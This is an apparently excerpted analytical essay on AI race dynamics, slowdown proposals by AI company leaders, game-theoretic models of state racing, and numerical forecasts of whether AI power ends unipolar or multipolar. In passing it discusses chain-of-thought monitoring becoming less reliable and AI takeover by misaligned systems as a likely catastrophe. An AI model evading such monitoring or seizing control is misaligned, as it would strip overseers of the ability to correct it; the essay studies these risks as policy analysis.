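The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes a July statement in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics called them naive about China and accused them of trying to shape regulation in their own favour. Some also asked why companies needed the government to stop work they could stop themselves. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone only changes which company comes first. This is true only while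 it has close rivals.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist published a more detailed appeal, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki 2026). Pachocki writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. One reason is that OpenAI watches for trouble by reading its models' written reasoning, and its evaluations suggest that this is becoming less reliable. Pachocki hopes that companies will often slow down voluntarily until the common limits described earlier are in place. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce those limits.

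This advice applies when several companies are closely matched. If one company pulled far ahead first, it could slow down without anyone's agreement. But its rivals would have lost most of their power to hold it to a shared limit, so enforcement would depend on governments. The lead would also change Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing quickly, which is the need for AI that can defend against other dangerous AI. There might be fewer dangerous AIs, but nobody outside the leading company would have a defence against that company's AI.

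#### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* applies the same idea to states by proposing that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan. In the scenario, alarming advances convince the American government that it has no control over events while the race continues, but its analysts insist that China would carry on if the United States slowed alone.

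People who want faster progress have criticized the plan, and they dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group isn't against growth, but that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the benefits. His reply assumes only that catastrophe is likely enough to justify a ten-year delay, not that it is inevitable.

Plan A assumes two leading states, neither of which can get what it wants without the other. They would find it much harder to agree if an American company had an intelligence explosion before anyone signed. American leaders might think they no longer needed China's consent, and Chinese leaders might see inspections as a way to delay China until it had lost. The deal could still work after a smaller transition, such as a merger of the American companies, because inspectors would have fewer projects to watch.

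#### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even purely self-interested states should avoid racing. The race is usually seen as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They think racing is worse than people assume when both sides do it, because it increases the risk of war and of losing control of AI. They also think racing alone is less rewarding, because a small lead may not bring domination.

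| What happens | Payoff in the usual view | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 |

They intend only the order of these numbers to matter, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But under the revised payoffs, a state still never does worse by racing. If the other state holds back, it gets 3 whether it races or not. If the other state races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

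The case against racing therefore depends on the further claim that a state can influence its rival through its own restraint, deterrence, or cooperation. Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance of holding back if this state races. Racing is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 1 if it races, so its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Holding back is worth 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 otherwise, so it is better only if it raises the rival's chance of holding back above about 47 percent. That is a large effect to expect from good example alone, so verification and penalties for cheating matter a great deal.

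In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think a real race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and companies published many of their best models. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still doubt that China is racing, and note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. But if one state were clearly about to gain a decisive advantage, the payoff for racing alone would rise back to 4, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Once it had the advantage, that state would have nobody left to race and could slow down.

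### Slowing down by the size of the lead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to slow down without letting China overtake them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with AI's capabilities, and that progress will seem fast even then. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that, under Amodei's proposal, democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This fits Anthropic's earlier position that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in computing power.

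Such a lead would not provide much time. If American companies were four months ahead and worked at half speed while China worked at full speed, the lead would last eight months and give them four extra months for safety work. If Chinese hackers stole the best American model in the meantime, the companies would lose the rest of their lead at once.

Amodei's rule requires one group of countries to have a clear lead. In a fast takeoff, that lead may shrink in time while growing in capability. If the lead is measured in time, the rule would then wrongly require the United States to speed up, even though its position had become stronger.

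Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead. A country could have the best model while its rival has more robots and factories, and a new release could reverse the ranking within a month. A difference in capability matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it is running out of time to act.

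Bauschard also accuses Amodei, less convincingly, of warning that AI could escape human control and then treating it as an obedient tool whenever China comes up. But in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks and could dominate democracies militarily if they avoided those risks. Amodei's claim in the same passage that American companies are carefully preventing alignment risks is weaker. Pachocki says no company has solved alignment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company does not yet have a plan to solve it for superintelligence, as Curi and colleagues report.

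Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but objects that the call to slow down comes from the head of the company that is winning. If every company slowed down equally, their ranking would probably stay the same, which would suit Anthropic. This is a good reason to let someone other than the leader set the pace, though not a reason to reject a slowdown.

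*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), a follow-up essay, proposes principles for legislation. It assumes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", where the risks depend heavily on how carefully each one works. If a single company pulled ahead, its conduct would matter even more, but lawmakers would find it harder to make it comply.

### Preparing for a dominant leader

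Keeping several companies level could stop any one of them from becoming dominant, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time for alignment, and that the balance would be difficult to engineer. Cotra instead proposes two rules, both of which would need a third party to check compliance. Companies would have to sell access to any model they use internally, as discussed earlier. They would also have to train their AI to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training it otherwise.

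Both rules would have to be in force before the leader became dominant. A company with many superintelligent workers might ignore an order to start selling access. The rule about obeying the law could last longer, because an AI trained to follow it would still refuse illegal orders after its company had pulled ahead. That would help only as long as someone other than the company wrote the laws. One reader replied to Cotra that full or partial nationalisation is more likely, with the executive branch controlling what AIs are trained to value. An AI that obeyed the law could then restrain officials as well, unless they could rewrite the law or retrain the AI.

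#### Pausing after one power wins

Supporters of a more pessimistic proposal think one power will probably end up with a monopoly on military force, whether through a treaty, a war or a takeover by AI. They doubt that hostile powers could keep building better AI for centuries without one of them gaining and using a decisive advantage. They would prefer to pause sooner, but if that fails, they want that power to stop developing AI once it has the monopoly, because the usual excuse, that a rival would otherwise get there first, will no longer apply.

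Some argue that keeping the peace is much easier for AI than building superintelligence safely. AIs about as capable as very good human experts might be enough to watch for secret weapons programmes and forbidden training runs. Their goal would be narrow, and people could understand it. A superintelligence, by contrast, would have to design a successor, which would design another, and each new AI would have to keep values that people could no longer check.

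The proposal depends on AIs that can disarm nuclear powers. These AIs would already have to be very capable, and people would have to trust them with weapons that no human army could resist. Whoever controlled them might choose to keep power and never end the pause. To prevent permanent stagnation, supporters suggest setting deadlines in advance, such as allowing the next step in AI development after a hundred years, but a dominant power could ignore these deadlines.

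Timing also matters. A power that becomes dominant before anyone builds superintelligence can still choose to pause, but if it becomes dominant by building one, a pause comes too late to avoid the most dangerous step. If power stays divided, a government that waited for one power to become dominant before pausing would never pause.

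## How do transitions change a forecast?

It is safer to forecast paths, meaning the state of the world today plus any change before the point of no return, than to count today's leading projects and assume the number will stay the same. A forecaster who makes that assumption can be badly wrong about both the polarity of the crucial period and the risk of disaster.

### Four paths

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is 90 percent likely to be multipolar now and 10 percent likely to be unipolar already because one project has a large hidden lead. The forecaster gives a multipolar world a 40 percent chance of becoming unipolar before the point of no return, and a unipolar world a 10 percent chance of becoming multipolar. The forecaster also estimates the chance of disaster separately for each path.

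| Path | Probability of the path | Chance of disaster on it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays multipolar | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.108 |
| Many to one | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.180 |
| Stays unipolar | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| One to many | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

The chance that the crucial period ends unipolar is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, although the chance that the world is unipolar today is 0.10. The total risk of disaster is about 0.32, but a forecaster who ignored transitions would estimate it at 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21.

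Most of that difference comes from the assumption that transitions are dangerous in themselves, because rivals may strike first or a project may cut corners to get ahead. The rest comes from miscounting the powers at the end. A forecaster who used the correct final probabilities but ignored how the world got there would put the risk at 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.3, or about 0.25.

That assumption deserves the most scrutiny. If moving from many powers to one were no more dangerous than staying multipolar, the total would fall back to 0.21. The 0.5 might also be an average of very different events. Suppose half of these transitions are government-led mergers, with a 0.3 risk of disaster, and half happen when one project's AI races ahead, with a 0.7 risk. The total would drop to about 0.25 if the forecaster became sure that any transition would be a merger, and rise to 0.39 if it would certainly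 be a runaway lead.

The calculation also shows the value of policies that make a transition less likely. Halving the chance that many powers become one, from 0.4 to 0.2, would reduce the total risk from 0.32 to about 0.27. Someone who assumed that the number of powers would stay the same would miss this benefit.

Scenario writers often sort their stories by polarity, which can hide changes within a story. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), bases its five scenarios on whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Each scenario splits into two endings. In one ending of the "Plateau" scenario, a company makes a breakthrough that puts it well ahead. Rivals start hiring its researchers, and four months later a maker of open-weight models has an AI that is about as good. The label "decentralised"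 fits the result but not the four months in which one company led. If the point of no return had come in those months, the label would have been misleading.

### The length of the crucial period

The 40 percent chance of a transition makes little sense without a time period. If a multipolar world has a 2 percent chance of becoming unipolar each month, the chance that this happens within n months is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

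| Length of the crucial period | Chance of a transition |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 11% |
| 12 months | 22% |
| 24 months | 38% |
| 36 months | 52% |

Two forecasters could agree about how unstable the race is and still disagree about whether it will be unipolar or multipolar at the point of no return, because one expects that point next summer and the other expects it in three years.

Nobody knows how long the period will last, so it may be easier to treat the transition and the point of no return as two events that could each happen in any month. If the transition has a 2 percent chance each month and the point of no return has a 3 percent chance, the transition comes first about 40 percent of the time, which is roughly the figure used above. If the monthly chance of the point of no return were 6 percent instead, the transition would come first about 25 percent of the time.

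A long period also makes it less informative to know whether the world is unipolar or multipolar today, because the world can change back. Suppose a multipolar world has a 2 percent chance each month of becoming unipolar, and a unipolar world has a 1 percent chance each month of becoming multipolar. After three years, a world that started multipolar would have a 44 percent chance of being unipolar, and one that started unipolar would have a 78 percent chance. After ten years, both chances would be about two-thirds, less than three percentage points apart.

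The weak point here is the assumption of a constant monthly rate. Some transitions, such as one project pulling far ahead of its rivals, depend on how fast AI research goes. If research became six times as fast, the monthly chance of such a transition might rise from 2 to 12 percent, and a crucial period of six months would then have a 54 percent chance of containing one. That is about the same as the chance over three years at the old rate, so a short crucial period is not necessarily stable.

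Other transitions depend on people and institutions. Courts, legislatures and treaty negotiators won't work six times as fast just because AI research does, so a sudden takeoff leaves little time for projects to merge lawfully or negotiate an agreement to pool their work. If those are the safer transitions, a faster takeoff makes the average transition more dangerous, even if the overall probability of a transition stays the same.

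A slowdown has the opposite effect. Suppose an agreement halves the monthly chance of a transition from 2 to 1 percent but stretches the crucial period from two years to four. The total chance is still 38 percent, but governments have twice as long to influence what kind of transition it is.

### Seventeen percent unipolar

Few published forecasts of polarity include numbers. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a 17 percent chance of a unipolar outcome, 25 percent of a multipolar one and 58 percent of an existential catastrophe, in which AI destroys or disempowers humanity. It gets these figures by estimating what the leading project will attempt and how likely each attempt is to avoid catastrophe.

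| The leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| A multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

In this estimate, unipolar attempts fail more often because they involve more haste and more risk of misuse, and they account for six-sevenths of the catastrophes.

Quoting the 17 percent as "the chance of a unipolar world" can mislead. The same table supports a 67 percent chance that the leading project tries to dominate, and a 40 percent chance of a unipolar outcome if there is no catastrophe. The 17 percent excludes a world takeover by a misaligned AI, which would itself be a single dominant power, because the essay counts that as a catastrophe. The essay also counts nations, not companies or AIs.

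The forecast covers the final outcome but not whether the world will be unipolar or multipolar during the years when people can still change that outcome. A world counts as multipolar only if no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of this century. The essay gives about even odds that one of the three outcomes will have begun by the end of 2031. It allows for intermediate states, such as a global moratorium or a standoff based on sabotage, but says they are unlikely to delay superintelligence by more than a few decades.

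The calculation also leaves out transitions. It assumes that every attempt at domination ends in either catastrophe or domination, but in two of the essay's stories the leader ends up sharing power, either under threat or by choice. If a fifth of the attempts that avoid catastrophe ended this way, the unipolar figure would fall from 17 to 13 percent and the multipolar figure would rise from 25 to 28 percent. That change is too small to matter much by itself, given how rough the estimates are, but the essay's method cannot show whether the true share is a fifth or a half.

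One commenter thought the essay assumed that a country would gain a decisive advantage before AI became a threat to everyone. The author replied that AI takeover was the most likely outcome, at 58 percent, and that a country would gain that advantage only with both a large secret lead and well-aligned superintelligence, an unlikely combination. The commenter had read a conditional forecast as an unconditional one. The condition is in a table near the end, where it is easy to miss.

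### Twenty-three percent for a small group

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges 2026), a post for the research organisation Forethought, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. This includes a group that sets the goals of the AIs that run the world and then steps back.

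Torges estimates a range for each route and adds the midpoints to get the total. The ranges are based on intuition and on a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitions. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, by theft, sabotage, faster adoption or greater investment. Its range is 2 to 10 percent, so it adds 6 points to the total. The other is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Routes that involve a company's leaders alone add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

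Torges says the total could be a few points lower, or could reach about 25 percent if less likely routes are included. The estimate leaves out worlds where power becomes concentrated without anyone seizing it.

Almost all the routes depend on a background estimate that one country has about a 70 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Torges is fairly uncertain about this number and says a different one could change the 23 percent total significantly. If a country did gain such an advantage, the chance that a small group controlled it would be very roughly one in three (23 divided by 70). If the chance of a decisive advantage were 35 percent instead of 70, the total would fall by nearly half.

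### Are the two forecasts in conflict?

The 17 percent and the 23 percent measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the two forecasts nearly agree. A democracy that dominated the world while its voters could still replace its leaders would count towards the 17 percent but not the 23. Torges also includes a route in which the leaders of the most powerful states make a deal to share control. A handful of people would then run a world that might still have several states of similar strength.

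The two forecasts differ even more in what they assume. Torges assumes that alignment works, which rules out most of the catastrophes that account for 58 percent of the other forecast.

The best comparison for Torges' 70 percent chance of a country gaining a decisive advantage is the share of unipolar outcomes if alignment works, which *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* doesn't give. Its 40 percent figure covers only worlds that avoid catastrophe, which understates the unipolar share because projects in multipolar worlds were more careful. If alignment worked for everyone, careless projects would mostly survive too, and the unipolar share would be close to the two-thirds of cases in which the leader tries to dominate. The two forecasts might therefore be very close, at about 67 and 70 percent. This calculation ignores misuse and assumes that every attempt at domination succeeds, so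 it shows only that the forecasts are compatible.

### Forecasting platforms

Anyone can submit a probability to the Metaculus question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023). An earlier version of the page showed a 50 percent chance from 54 forecasters, with a range from 17 to 74 percent. By late 2025, the forecast was 33 percent from 59 forecasters. A forecast with so few participants and such a wide range can easily move 17 points without any important news.

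The question is also much narrower than its title. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, quotes the rule for settling it. The answer is yes if more than half of world economic output is attributable to the single most powerful AI system within five years of the first transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that raises economic growth to 20 or 30 percent a year.

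Five years of 25 percent growth would roughly triple world output. If AI only added to what the economy already produced, about two-thirds of output would be new, and one system would have to account for three-quarters of that to reach half of the total. An AI that enforced a world treaty while people and other AIs ran the economy would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but the answer to the forecasting question would still be no. The answer could be yes if a law-abiding company's one excellent AI did most of the world's work, even if the company ruled nobody.

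The question also covers the wrong years for forecasting the crucial period. Its five-year window starts when AI is already transforming growth, but Kokotajlo's main argument was that the point of no return may come before that.

The wording matters just as much in another public forecasting question, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. The answer is no if there are several superintelligences and no singleton. Participants also discussed what counts as a superintelligence, because if vastly greater intelligence in one domain were enough, the rules would need many exceptions to exclude existing AIs.

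### Surveys of experts

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign policy experts between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46 percent expect frontier AI to be concentrated in 2035 and 54 percent expect it to be widespread. Respondents answered with a slider that ran from two or three actors at one end to dozens at the other. Only 10 percent placed the slider near the middle.

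Neither end of that slider describes a unipolar world, because even two or three evenly matched developers would be multipolar in the sense that matters for domination. The survey therefore provides evidence about whether there will be few or many developers, but almost none about whether there will be one or several. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, also defines the frontier as whatever is technically possible at the time. If in 2035 dozens of countries could build the best models of 2026 but only two could build the latest ones, the right answer would be "concentrated".

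CFR attributes the split to two incompatible views of how AI will develop. Some experts expect progress to keep requiring more data and computing power, which would keep the number of developers small. Others expect new methods or chips to make frontier models much cheaper. Expectations also differ by age, with 61 percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and older, the largest age group. Many more respondents consider themselves knowledgeable about international relations (73 percent) than about AI (39 percent).

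A survey by the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, comes closer to asking about a single dominant power. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 447 experts in late 2025. Seven percent expected the United States to be the dominant power in 2036, 4 percent expected China to be, and about nine in ten expected a bipolar or multipolar world. Yet 58 percent thought that by then AI would match or exceed human cognitive abilities at any task. Even if they included all 11 percent who expected a dominant power, at least 47 percent of the experts expected such AI without one.

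This is evidence that many specialists don't see a link between very capable AI and unipolarity, but it doesn't show that the chance of a dominant power is 11 percent, because the experts were picking the most likely outcome. If all 447 had thought there was a 30 percent chance of a dominant power, none would have picked it, and the figure would have been zero. The experts also judged national power in general, including armies, trade and diplomacy, and may have given little thought to how such AI could change the balance.

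### Russell's three outcomes

In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseen occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would rule the world with a monopoly on the most powerful weapons. Russell thought hostile powers could not keep building such weapons without using them, and he expected an atomic war once the Soviet Union had enough bombs.

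The century ended with nearly 200 sovereign states, several of them nuclear powers. Russell had left out the possibility of a tense but lasting standoff. Nobody developed a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, so neither superpower could expect to survive an attack on the other. Their leaders gradually came to see nuclear war as unwinnable, and in 1972 they signed a treaty that limited missile defences.

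The mistake is easy to make when the period is long and the rate is a guess. If the chance of a world war or world government is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one within 49 years is 92 percent. At 1 percent a year, it is 39 percent. Nobody in 1951 could have measured the right rate, and it probably changed as governments adapted to nuclear weapons.

One failed prediction doesn't prove that Russell's reasoning was worthless. The world came close to nuclear war more than once, and some people think the true chance of Russell's outcomes was about even. But if we read his prediction as 90 percent confidence, he gave what actually happened a 10 percent chance, while someone who had said 50 percent would have given it five times that.

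Russell was also partly right. By 2000 the United States was the only superpower, so a prediction of unipolarity would have done better than one of world government. Even then, the United States could not have safely disarmed Russia or China, and its lead has shrunk since. The half-century after Russell's prediction included a long two-sided standoff and then a period of American dominance, and a forecast of only the final outcome would not describe that sequence.

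People who argue that competition between AI powers can't last reason much as Russell did. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* at least avoids the gap in Russell's list, because it counts a standoff that lasts until the end of the century as multipolar. Supporters can also point out that faster technological progress would test a standoff far more often than the Cold War did. That is a reason to use a higher rate, but they still have to guess what the rate is.

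A forecaster can reduce the error from a bad guess about the transition rate by considering several rates and changing their weights as time passes. Suppose yearly transition rates of 5 percent and 1 percent seem equally plausible. After ten years without a transition, the chance that the higher rate is right falls to 40 percent, and after 49 years it falls to 12 percent. The weights change slowly, which is a problem if the crucial period lasts only a few years.

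### Signs that a transition is near

Forecasters can learn faster by watching for signs that tend to come before a transition. How much a sign should change a forecast depends on how much more often it appears when a transition is coming than when it isn't. If the chance of a transition is 2 percent a month, the chance of one within a year is 22 percent. A sign that is three times as likely when a transition is coming raises this to 45 percent. A sign that is only 1.2 times as likely raises it to 25 percent, a change hardly worth reporting.

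The directions in this table are judgements based on how each transition would work.

| Sign | Which way it should move the forecast | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| One company's internal AI reaches research milestones at ever shorter intervals, and its rivals' AI doesn't | Strongly towards one project | Outsiders may not find out in time |
| A leader stops selling its best models | Towards one project | It may be short of chips or worried about safety |
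| A government merges or nationalises AI companies | Towards one project in that country | Other countries may keep their own |
| One project's share of the world's computing power jumps | Towards one project | It may use the chips for customers rather than research |
| Thieves copy a leading model, or its developer publishes the weights | Towards many projects | The copies go out of date within months |
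| A rival catches up in chips as well as in test scores | Strongly towards many projects | This usually takes years |
| Rivals accept inspections and a common limit | Towards staying multipolar | A treaty that nobody can leave may create a singleton |

CFR's respondents mostly agree on whether the more public signs point to AI capabilities concentrating or spreading. More than 60 percent told Brandt and Segal that nationalising a frontier AI company would concentrate capabilities, and as many said the same of a serious accident that harmed national security or public safety. More than 65 percent thought a major open release would spread capabilities. A smaller majority, 53 percent, expected a conflict between the United States and China to concentrate them, perhaps because both countries would guard their AI more closely. Most surprisingly, 43 percent expected a binding treaty to concentrate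 capabilities, possibly because they were thinking of agreements that limit the number of nuclear powers.

More than 70 percent of the experts thought an accident would make the rules for AI more coherent. A government might respond by merging its companies, which reduces the number of projects, or by agreeing on limits with its rivals, which leaves the number unchanged. After an accident, a forecaster should therefore raise the probability of some transition immediately, but wait for the government's response before deciding on the direction.

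In a race between states, computing power is probably a better indicator than test scores. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts the American lead at only a few months in research but about ninefold in computing power, which would take China years to match. A new Chinese model that halved the research gap should therefore move a forecast less than a lasting fall in the computing ratio from nine to four. Among American companies, test scores may be the better indicator, since these companies can buy similar chips and the important differences are in how much their AI helps their own research.

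Promises to slow down are weak evidence that companies will do so until somebody can check them. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by AI companies' employees, argues that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure could lead the executives to break their promises. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, explains why the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A company that planned to race ahead would also have reason to endorse restraint in public, so the statements would be fairly likely whether or not the companies intended to slow down.

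More specific commitments would be better evidence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Amodei now proposes for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. If such a law passed, forecasters should lower the monthly chance that one company pulls away but expect a longer crucial period, so the total chance of a transition might stay about the same. The evaluators could be even more useful for forecasting than the speed limit, because they would see a company's internal milestones months before anyone could infer them from its products. If they lost that access without a good explanation, it would be one of the clearest public signs that the company was about to pull away from its rivals.
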